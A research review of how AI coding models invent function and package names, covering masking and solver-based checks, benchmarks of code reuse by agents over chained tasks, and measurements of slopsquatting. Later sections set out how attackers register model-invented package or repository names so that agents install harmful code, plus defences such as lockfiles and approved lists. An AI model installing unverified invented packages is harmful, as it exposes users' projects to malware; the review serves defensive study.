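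The system would have blocked 982 (23%) of the 4,231 compiling answers that Gemma 2 2B wrote without restrictions. It does not support functions defined later, types that the programmer defines, or most imports. Biagiola and colleagues note that systems of this kind therefore cannot yet run on benchmarks made from whole repositories. The trials of type restrictions provide little direct evidence about reusing a project's helpers, since a system that cannot handle the project's imports would reject the line that imports `round_price`.

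Models blocked from using a name also sometimes fail to finish. In Mündler and colleagues' trial, CodeLlama tried to call `sort` on a number, which has no such method. The mask blocked the call, so the model wrote `toString` instead, then kept adding text operations without completing the line.

Training can reduce the conflict. Biagiola and colleagues rewarded two models for writing code that the system accepts. Qwen2.5's pass rate on HumanEval with restrictions rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without them.

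They also used TOML, a simple format for configuration files, to test rules that reject nothing valid. The score was the share of files identical to the reference.

| Model | Free | Complete rules | Rules that forbid a space before `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80B) | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

Complete rules helped the weakest model a great deal but did not help the strongest, since that model made almost no syntax errors. Forbidding one optional space made the strongest model nearly useless, mostly because it ran out of time. A restriction on function names could do similar damage if the list were out of date or incomplete, although this trial did not test that.

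### Checking against a graph of the repository

*SemanticForge* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that covers whole Python repositories. It uses static analysis and records of test runs to build a graph of a project's code and the links between its parts. One model writes queries that select the relevant part of the graph, and CodeLlama then writes the code.

While CodeLlama writes, the system keeps the five most promising partial answers. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks these answers against rules from the graph. The rules cover things such as the types and number of arguments and access to private members, so they address wrong signatures as well as invented functions.

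The test used 850 tasks from 50 repositories. The researchers compared SemanticForge with their own versions of RAG-Code, which finds context with an embedding search, and CodePlan, which divides the task into smaller ones. All three systems used CodeLlama to write the code.

| System | Passes tests | Breaks a rule | Compiles but fails a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Code | 40.1% | 30.8% | 36.2% |
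| CodePlan | 42.3% | 31.5% | 33.8% |
| SemanticForge | 49.8% | 14.7% | 23.1% |

SemanticForge broke about half as many rules as the other systems. The systems also select context differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the solver. The paper reports the reduction in rule-breaking as 49.8% in its abstract and as 52% and 89% elsewhere, and its table supports the 52%.

Zhang and colleagues also claim formal guarantees of correctness, which are hard to reconcile with SemanticForge still breaking a rule in one answer out of seven. The solver has only a tenth of a second per step, so it may run out of time and miss some violations. They did not compare SemanticForge with coding agents, which can run their code and correct it.

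### Practical limits

Masking requires access to the model's probabilities. Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that commercial services returned the chosen tokens without the full set of probabilities. A company using such a service cannot add its own mask, even if it has a perfect list of its helper functions. The provider could run the check itself, as some already do to guarantee that output follows a given data format.

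The checks also take time. Monitor-guided decoding raised the average time per answer from 22.6 to 41.3 seconds with one model, and ToolGen roughly doubled the time per answer. The type restriction increased the typical time by 39% to 52%. All three tools were research prototypes, so a product could probably be faster.

Half-written code is harder to analyse because ordinary parsers and type checkers expect a complete program. After `parseInt(num`, they would just report a missing bracket. Mündler and colleagues had to write more than 11,000 lines of new code to judge unfinished programs, and still covered only part of the language. Language servers can analyse unfinished code, but Agrawal and colleagues warn that these servers rely on rules of thumb, which can suggest wrong names or omit right ones. An omission is worse when a mask restricts the model to the suggested names than in an editor,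 where the programmer can ignore the list and type the name.

Missing type information in Python code hampers Jedi, as it does type checkers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the static check used for their validity score can make similar mistakes.

### Language servers as tools for agents

A coding agent can get much of the same information without access to probabilities by querying a language server as it works. The server's response is added to the model's input as text, so the model can use or ignore it. The agent can also still call a function it is about to create.

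The evidence that querying a language server helps a model search code is stronger than the evidence that it prevents invented names. Xu's agent searched more accurately with a language server than with grep, but its task was to list existing calls, not to write new ones. Le Quang and colleagues studied new code and found little benefit from a language server's output, though the model in their experiment could not query the server for more.

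An agent also has to decide when to look up names. A model may write `price.round_to` without looking up the methods of `price`, because it already assigns the invented name a high probability. ToolGen addressed this through training, while Hermes avoids the decision by checking every edit automatically. The gain from an automatic check in the chip-design trial is encouraging, but that checker was not a language server. To measure a language server's effect on invented names, researchers would need to run the same agent with and without one and count the calls to nonexistent functions in the code it submits.

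## Trials of coding agents over successive tasks

Nearly all the trials so far give a model a single task. In a real project, an agent may work on the same repository for weeks, and the functions it writes for one task become existing functions for the next. RepoReuse, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, tests agents under these conditions with 75 chains of five tasks each. The chains are based on five established Python libraries, including the charting library seaborn. The agent's code stays in the repository after each task, and the next task builds on it.

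Ma and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. Each model worked through every chain in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which give a model its tools and run it in a loop. In mini-SWE-agent, the model can only use shell commands, while OpenCode also has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The eight combinations of model and program produced 3,000 answers.

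### Tasks built around existing functions

To know which functions an agent should reuse, the researchers choose the functions first and have a model write the tasks around them:

1. A program reads the library's syntax trees and maps which functions call which.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is not one of the tested models, starts at an internal function and follows the map one call at a time, collecting functions that belong together. From the second task on, it starts from the previous task's code and also receives a library function that the chain has not used yet.
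3. The same model writes a task and a reference solution that has to call the collected functions. The task describes only the required behaviour and never names the library functions.
4. A program runs the reference solution to obtain the expected test results. It also checks that an empty solution fails and that the reference solution really calls the collected functions.

The *reuse targets* are the existing functions that the reference solution calls. From the second task on, each task has an average of 1.9 targets from the library and 2.4 from the agent's own earlier code. Each task specifies the names and location of the new functions, so a program can match the agent's versions to those in the reference solution.

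Before the first task, the researchers delete the library's tests and version history, which could give away answers. Each task starts a new session, so the agent remembers nothing from earlier ones. From the second task on, the task description lists the name, signature and behaviour of every function the agent has already written, with a note encouraging the agent to reuse them. Every prompt also includes an instruction to reuse existing modules where that makes sense, so low reuse cannot come from a lack of instructions.

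### Reuse, reading and rewriting

Let T be the set of reuse targets for a task, C the functions the agent's new code calls directly, and R the functions whose code the agent read during the task.

- *Reuse rate* = |T ∩ C| / |T|
- *Recall* = |T ∩ R| / |T|
- *Duplicated-chain rate* = chains in which the agent has rewritten at least one target so far / all chains

The first two metrics have separate values for library functions and for functions the agent wrote. The reuse rate resembles RepoExec's dependency invocation rate, except that an agent gets no credit for defining its own function with the same name. Reading just one line of a function's body is enough to count towards recall.

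A target counts as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but calls at least 80% of the functions the target calls. Python's built-in functions don't count, and the rule applies only to targets that call at least three others. If a target calls three or four functions, the new code has to call all of them.

Suppose an agent's first task in the shop is to write `order_total`, which calls `find_discount`, `convert_currency`, `add_tax`, `add_shipping` and `round_price`. The second task is to create an invoice, and the reference solution calls `order_total` and an older function, `format_address`. The agent reads both but calls only `format_address`, and recalculates the total with `find_discount`, `convert_currency`, `add_tax` and `round_price`. Recall is 100% for both kinds of function, but the reuse rate is 100% for the shop's older code and 0% for the agent's own. The new code calls four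 of the five functions that `order_total` calls, or 80%, so the chain now counts as duplicated.

The rule misses many copies. A short helper such as `round_price` probably calls fewer than three functions, so an agent could rewrite it in every task without affecting the duplicated-chain rate. The rule also misses a copy that does the same work with different calls. The true share of chains with a rewritten function may be higher than the reported rate.

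### Results over five tasks

The table shows averages over the eight combinations of model and agent program. The agent's self-reuse starts at the second task because it has no code of its own before then.

| Measure | First task | Fifth task |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Own functions reused | 83.9% (second task) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a rewritten function | 13.8% | 50.8% |

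As the chains of tasks went on, the agents read far less of the relevant library code but reused almost as much of it as before. By the fifth task, they were calling at least a quarter of the library targets without having read them in that session. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents copied these calls from their own earlier code.

Copying a call is quick and may well be correct, but it shows only one way to use a function. For example, the call `round_price(amount, "EUR")` does not show that the function also accepts `mode="down"`. RepoReuse does not measure how often copying leads to wrong signatures, because the reuse rate ignores arguments and the benchmark does not sort failed tests by cause.

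The agents in every combination read at least 98.9% of the target functions they had written themselves, yet reuse still fell. Better search could not have helped much here.

Pass rates barely changed over the chain of tasks. In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek wrote `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from its values. The next task asked for summaries of such centred values and listed this function among those available. DeepSeek read the function's code in full, then wrote the grouping and centring again. Its answer passed all ten tests but took 262 lines, compared with 68 for the reference solution.

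Once a chain contains one rewritten function, it stays in the count of duplicated chains, so their share grows even if the risk per task is constant. At a constant risk of 13.8%, independent of earlier tasks, the expected share after five tasks would be 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ = 52%, close to the observed 50.8%. The increase therefore does not show that agents rewrite functions more often in later tasks. The fall in self-reuse is better evidence that they get worse at reusing code.

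The models differed considerably. These are the results with OpenCode, averaged over all five tasks except in the last column:

| Model | Library targets reused | Own functions reused | Tasks with all tests passed | Duplicated chains after the fifth task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 75.7% | 86.4% | 72.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61.6% | 67.0% | 44.5% | 52.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.1% | 73.7% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
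| Qwen3.7-plus | 50.5% | 67.8% | 30.4% | 69.3% |

DeepSeek reused the most code and solved the most tasks in both agent programs. A better model may do both well, so this does not show that reuse made its answers correct. Reading more code did not always lead to more reuse. GPT-5.6 Terra viewed 1,150 lines per task in mini-SWE-agent and 479 in OpenCode, but its reuse of library functions was almost the same, at 62.8% and 61.6%.

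### Telling the agent about its earlier work

Ma and colleagues then varied the information the task description gave about the agent's earlier functions, using Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode and the same 75 chains each time. The functions themselves were always in the repository.

| Information about earlier functions | Own functions reused | Library targets read | Tests passed | Duplicated chains after the fifth task |
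|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 72.4% | 89.3% |
| Names, signatures and behaviour | 67.8% | 35.1% | 71.9% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% | 94.7% |

Giving agents the list of names and signatures more than doubled self-reuse, while giving them the full source code made no difference. The source code also contained every name and signature, so a lack of information cannot explain the difference between the two.

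The wording of the notes may explain the result. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, only the list came with a note encouraging the agent to reuse its earlier functions, so the effect of the format is mixed with the effect of the encouragement. The agent also read above the list that the repository "already contains" these modules, but above the source code it read that the files had been submitted in earlier rounds, which a model could take for a record of past work. Repeating the experiment with the same introduction for both formats would separate the effect of the format from that of the wording.

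With the list, however, the agent opened about half as many files per task (13.5 instead of 27.7) and reused fewer of the library's functions (50.5% instead of 58.9%). An agent with a list of its own functions seems to explore the codebase less, and the list did not mention the library's functions. A team that gives its agent such a list should probably also include the project's older helpers, although the experiment did not test this.

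### When a missed target is not a mistake

Like other scores based on a reference solution, the reuse rate can penalise a suitable alternative. It also counts only direct calls. If the reference solution calls `round_price` and an agent calls `order_total`, which rounds the price itself, the agent loses credit for a sensible choice. A fully automated pipeline builds the tasks, so nobody has judged whether each target was the best function to use.

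In the seaborn example, `center_within_groups` returns rows ready for display. A programmer who needed summaries might prefer to move the centring into a smaller helper that both this function and the new summary function could call. The agents could not do this because their instructions forbade changes to existing files.

That rule causes a second problem because the agents' earlier functions were often faulty. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, about 70% of tasks ended with at least one failed test. An agent that notices a fault in its own function cannot correct it in place, so writing a new version may be the best choice. This could also be one reason DeepSeek, whose functions worked more often, reused more of them.

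These objections weaken the absolute figures more than the comparisons. All three versions of the memory experiment used the same tasks and targets, so alternative solutions can hardly explain a difference between 30% and 68%. The fall in self-reuse over a chain is less certain, because the later tasks differ from the earlier ones and their targets may be less natural choices. But when the agent received no list, self-reuse on the same tasks fell only from 34.2% to 32.1%, which suggests that the tasks don't fully explain the larger fall.

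In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid such ambiguity by writing small C++ repositories by hand. The repositories already contain the right function or structure, and a hidden check looks for signs that the model has bypassed it. Three of the 21 cases concern reuse. In one, the model must add support for filters written on a single line, such as `status=open, priority=3`, to a program that already has code for validating filters. The hidden check looks for signs of a second validator, such as a new call to the function that converts text into a number.

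Of 23 combinations of model and setup, 22 passed one of the three reuse cases, and none passed the other two, including the filter case. Results this uneven reflect the individual cases more than a general rate of missed reuse. For one of the unsolved cases, the paper's text reports that 16 answers passed the tests and failed only the design check, but its table shows none that did. Searching for clues also assumes one intended design, so this approach has a problem similar to RepoReuse's.

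### Finding the relevant lines

RepoReuse counts a function as read if the agent has seen one line of its body. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. It covers 848 reported issues from 203 repositories in ten programming languages. An agent has to find the code needed to resolve each issue and return the five most relevant passages, without writing any code.

To define the relevant lines, the researchers took at least two successful attempts at each issue by other agents and kept the lines read in every attempt. A model then added a few passages that seemed essential, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The average issue has 1,578 relevant lines in 4.3 files.

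Five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, found 64% to 68% of the relevant files but returned only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines. They were limited to five passages, but five well-chosen passages could cover 95% of the lines, so the limit did not cause the low coverage. Keyword search with BM25 found only 8% of the files. CoSIL, a specialised tool that explores the links between pieces of code, returned 79% of the relevant lines, the most of any system.

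The gap between files and lines matters for reuse because an agent can open `money.py` and still overlook `round_price`. But the 14% to 19% figure probably understates how well the agents do. Successful agents often read long stretches of a file and need only part of what they read, and the lines they didn't need still count as relevant if every attempt included them.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving the selected passages to another agent, which had to fix the issue without seeing the rest of the repository. On a sample of issues, it fixed 59.7% with the reference passages, 59.3% with CoSIL's, and 41% to 50% with those from the five general agents. Many of the lines the general agents missed therefore cannot have been essential.

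SWE-Explore also removed some of the reference passages, sometimes putting random code in their place. On the easier issues, the success rate rose sharply once the agent saw between half and three-quarters of the passages, and the random code then did little harm. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, code similar to the answer lowered pass rates. Random code may be easier to ignore, and SWE-Explore also used newer models.

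SWE-Explore treats every issue separately, so it cannot show whether agents search less thoroughly as they complete more tasks. In addition, its targets are passages for the agent to read, whether or not the solution calls any functions in them.

### Redundancy in growing programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program from scratch and extend it each time the requirements grew, whereas RepoReuse has them work in an existing library. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total. One problem begins with a search tool for Python files, which later has to support five more languages and search by code structure. The agents choose how to organise the program, and hidden tests check only its behaviour.

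The benchmark measures redundancy as *verbosity*, the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate the structure of other code:

verbosity = |wasteful lines ∪ duplicated lines| / |all lines|

Verbosity increased in 75.5% of the runs by 15 models. Nearly all the growth came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while wasteful patterns became only 0.3% more frequent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, seven command-line options each had their own pair of almost identical branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a function. This mistake is related to missed reuse but differs from it because there was no existing helper to call, and the measure does not separate the two.

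A prompt that listed wasteful habits to avoid initially lowered verbosity by 28% to 36% for three GPT models, but the code still became more redundant from stage to stage with two of them. The share of stages that GPT-5.5 solved completely also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Pass rates also followed a different pattern from those in RepoReuse, falling from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end on the tests of each stage's main features. Redundancy does not appear to be the main reason for the drop. The share of duplicated lines had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.04) and only a weak one with its cost (0.11). The later stages may be harder. The harm from duplication may also take longer to appear than the three to eight stages of a run.

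Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 Python repositories on GitHub. Verbosity averaged 44% in the agents' programs and 19% in the repositories. It grew by about 1.4 percentage points per stage in the agents' programs, and by a median of 0.2 points between sampled versions of the repositories. These growth rates are hard to compare because one copied function changes the percentage much more in a small new program than in a large old one.

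*More Code, Less Reuse* offers a closer comparison because its agents and human programmers contributed to the same project, crewAI. The researchers used embeddings to compare each new function in 617 pull requests with every function already in the project, excluding functions that were only moved or renamed. They scored each pull request by the highest similarity they found, which averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people.

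This is consistent with the complaints about duplicated code that Tufano and colleagues heard from developers. But similar functions do not always do the same job, and the researchers had no list of functions that each pull request should have reused. Their formula is also undefined for a pull request that adds no functions. If they scored those pull requests as zero, part of the gap could come from agents adding functions more often than people do.

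## Measurements of invented package names and their misuse

An invented import can expose a project to attack, because anyone may be able to register the made-up name as a public package.

Python programmers install public packages from the registry PyPI with the command `pip install`, and JavaScript programmers use the registry npm in much the same way. Anybody with an email address can publish on either, and installing a package can run code that its publisher wrote. An attack takes three steps:

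1. A model recommends a package that does not exist, and gives the same name to many users.
2. An attacker registers the name and publishes harmful code under it.
3. A developer or a coding agent follows the recommendation and installs the package.

Security researchers call the misuse of invented package names slopsquatting. The word dates from April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), but the researcher Bar Lanyado had documented the problem in 2023. In a later test, Lanyado found that models kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli` instead of using the correct name, `huggingface_hub[cli]`. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Lanyado published a harmless package under the wrong name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those downloads probably came from automatic copying or from people who had guessed the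 name themselves, so the number does not show how many users followed a model's advice.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the usual baseline for measuring invented package names. For this study, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. For the other half, a model turned descriptions of popular packages into programming tasks.

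An import line names a module, which may have a different name from its package, as with `PIL` and Pillow in Delulu. The researchers therefore collected package names from install commands instead of import lines, and also asked each model which packages it would need for the finished code and, separately, for the original task. Of the 2.23 million names they collected, 19.7% were in neither registry. The average was 5.2% for the commercial models, which were all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open ones. These are shares of the recommended packages, not of the code samples.

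To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs names that models repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Only 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real package's name, so few were simple misspellings.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers:

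| Model | Invented share of all packages mentioned | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini comes out worst in one column and best in the other, mainly because it returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

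The table uses figures from the paper's November 2026 version, which replace an earlier range of 4.62% to 6.10%. The earlier figures came from comparing the names with a 2025 package list that lacked newer packages. Some correct imports were also counted as invented names because the module and its package had different names. For the new version, Churilov checked every name against the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart.

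Churilov concludes that the newer models invent package names about as often as the commercial models of 2024, and that the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 has caught up with the others. The comparison is only approximate, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. Unlike an agent, none of the models could look up a package.

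Small models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Giving the models retrieved information lowered the rate to 11.5%. Mistakenly counting modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the original rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

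All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. These names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package. Earlier versions of the paper reported 127 shared names, but most of the names later removed were correct imports.

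Outsiders cannot register some of these names, because four begin with a prefix that belongs to an organisation and PyPI blocks some others. When Churilov sent the earlier, longer list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket, they identified 53 names that an outsider could have registered.

### Names that are already in the request

In those studies, the models invented the names themselves. A user can also ask for a package that does not exist, perhaps after reading an outdated guide or another model's answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested models with 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some asked for code that uses a made-up package, compiler option or language feature, while others asked for something mathematically impossible.

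All 17 models were open-weight, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. They wrote code with no basis in fact for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. They gave sound answers to the remaining 15%, for example by correcting a misspelled package name. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

The next table shows how often models of each size went along with a request.

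| Model size (parameters) | Mathematically impossible | Plausible but non-existent | npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising an impossible task, but their advantage was smaller at noticing that a package did not exist. This is probably because textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, while nobody writes about a package that was never published. The smaller models ran at reduced numerical precision, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of size.

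The 61% measures how often large models accept a false premise from the user, not how often they invent the packages they recommend. The programming languages also rank differently on the two kinds of test. The models Dasu and colleagues tested accepted 94% of the made-up npm packages and 63% of the made-up Python modules, whereas the models Churilov tested invented Python packages more often than JavaScript ones. The two studies used different models, but a low rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on the other.

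Models were more likely to be misled by requests that looked normal. They corrected or questioned 86% of misspelled package names, but very few made-up names without a misspelling. They wrote baseless code for 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, compared with 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. Each request had only one wording, so differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap. In 19% of the faulty answers, the model warned that something in the request might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway.

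### Registrations and downloads

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by the security researcher Charlie Eriksen, describes how a package name invented by one model, `react-codeshift`, ended up in other agents' instructions. In October 2025, a developer published 47 model-written skills, which are text files with instructions for coding agents. At least two of them included an instruction to run `npx react-codeshift`, which downloads a package of that name from npm and runs it. No such package existed. The name looks like a blend of two real tools' names, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

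Other developers copied the files, mostly by copying the whole repository, until 237 repositories contained the command. Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 to keep it from an attacker. The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and one to four on each of the next five days. Unused packages normally get no downloads after the first day, so Eriksen attributes the later ones to agents following the skills. This is plausible, but download counts do not identify who made the request. Nobody was harmed, and none of the 237 repositories was a major project.

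Churilov measured how often people register invented package names in general. The list of names that all five models had invented became public by mistake on 30 April 2026, so Churilov could compare those names with invented names that had stayed private. By 7 November, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. Publication made no detectable difference to the registration rate, but the groups were too small for the test to detect anything less than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

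At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who, like Eriksen, registered a name to keep attackers from using it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Even so, attackers seem not to register most invented names, at least within six months.

The same problem affects repository addresses, and Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call it HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. They gave six models only the name of a GitHub repository and asked for the command to copy it, so the models had to supply the owner. The answers were wrong 92.4% of the time for ten popular repositories created in 2025, compared with 0.9% for five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018. The newer repositories were probably missing from the training data, just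 as a company's private helpers are. About 27% of the answers for the newer repositories named a nonexistent owner that anybody could have registered.

Looking up the address removed most of these errors. In 1,381 runs of the coding agent Cursor CLI, the address was right 93.4% of the time when the agent searched the web first, and wrong 99.1% of the time when it did not. The agent decided whether to search, and did not do so in about a third of the runs. Spira and colleagues therefore recommend that the software around the model require a search before every download. Searching does not help much when two projects share a name. For one such repository, about half the answers to one wording of the request were still wrong.

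Companies disagreed about who should fix the problem. GitHub replied that creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour, and Anthropic and Cursor considered the report outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes. Google passed it to a product team. ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, said it was considering reserving high-risk names.

### Internal imports that look like public packages

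None of these studies measured what happens when a model gets the name of a repository's own module wrong. Suppose a model working on the shop writes `from shop_money import round_price`, although the function is in `shop.utils.money`. Python reports that there is no module named `shop_money`, the same error it gives when a public package isn't installed. An agent might then try to fix the import with `pip install shop_money`.

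If nobody has registered that name, the command fails and the agent has to look elsewhere. If an attacker has registered it, the installation succeeds. The import will probably still fail, because the attacker's package has no `round_price`, but by then the harmful code may already have run.

A correct import can lead to the same mistake if the script is in a subfolder, because Python starts its search in the script's own folder and may not find `shop`. The wrong path `shop.helpers.money` is probably less risky, because the error message contains `shop.helpers`, which looks like part of the project.

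There seems to be no documented case of an agent installing a public package in place of a repository's own module, so this risk is an inference. The nearest precedent is an attack called dependency confusion, which has worked against private packages.

Many companies keep internal packages in a private registry, and their installation tools may check a public registry too. In 2021, Alex Birsan showed that he could get code into more than 35 companies by publishing packages under their internal names. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* suggests that models could make this easier by recommending internal names they have seen in leaked code. It calls the idea speculative and reports no known attacks of this kind.

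JavaScript projects often define short aliases for their own folders, and an alias such as `@shop/money` looks exactly like an npm package name. Churilov removed such aliases before counting invented packages, so the published rates exclude them. A company can protect itself by registering the prefix `@shop` on npm, since only the owner of a prefix can publish under it. For both languages, a sensible precaution is to have the agent search the repository for a missing name before it installs anything.

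### Checks before installation

The simplest check is to look up whether a package exists. This can warn a programmer early, but it adds little protection during installation because pip and npm already stop when they cannot find a package. It also fails when it is needed most, because once an attacker registers an invented name, the package exists.

Many invented package names are already registered. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the package names that small local models invented were on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. An invented name can also match a legitimate package with a different purpose. One of Dasu and colleagues' models recommended `pywfm` for reading the output of an oscilloscope, an instrument that displays electrical signals, but `pywfm` is a machine-learning tool from 2015.

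A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents. Tech Jacks Solutions, a cybersecurity site, advises companies to check whether their automated builds enforce these records, for example with `npm ci` or `pip install --require-hashes`. `npm ci` stops if the lockfile does not match the project's list of dependencies, and pip's option rejects any package without a matching hash. With either command, a build cannot install an invented package unless somebody has already added it to the record.

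A lockfile does not, however, prevent an agent from adding a malicious package. If an agent runs `npm install` with an attacker's package name, npm normally downloads the package and adds it to the lockfile. Every later installation that enforces the lockfile will then install the same package. The new entry does appear in the proposed change, where a reviewer can question it.

A minimum age for packages helps against names that an attacker has just registered, because it gives registries and security companies time to find the malware. But it also delays legitimate new packages, and an attacker can wait. In Churilov's data, half of the registrations of unpublished names came within 89 days of the start of the observation period, and a minimum age of a few days would have protected users only briefly after each one. None of the studies tested such a rule.

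An approved list allows only reviewed packages, so it blocks an unknown name whether or not an attacker has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues consider an approved list more effective than a check against the whole registry, but call it a blunt method that needs constant updating. The table compares the three rules for a package the project does not use yet, assuming the reviewers have not approved an attacker's package by mistake.

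| Recommended name | Package must exist | Package must be 30 days old | Package must be on the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has registered it | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An attacker registered it last week | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| An attacker registered it last year | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| It belongs to an approved package with another purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

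The last row is the package version of calling `truncate_price` instead of `round_price`, which no check of names can catch.

A team could let an agent install anything in the lockfile and require a person's approval only for a new package name. Most installations repeat packages the project already uses, so this would slow the agent down less than reviewing every installation.
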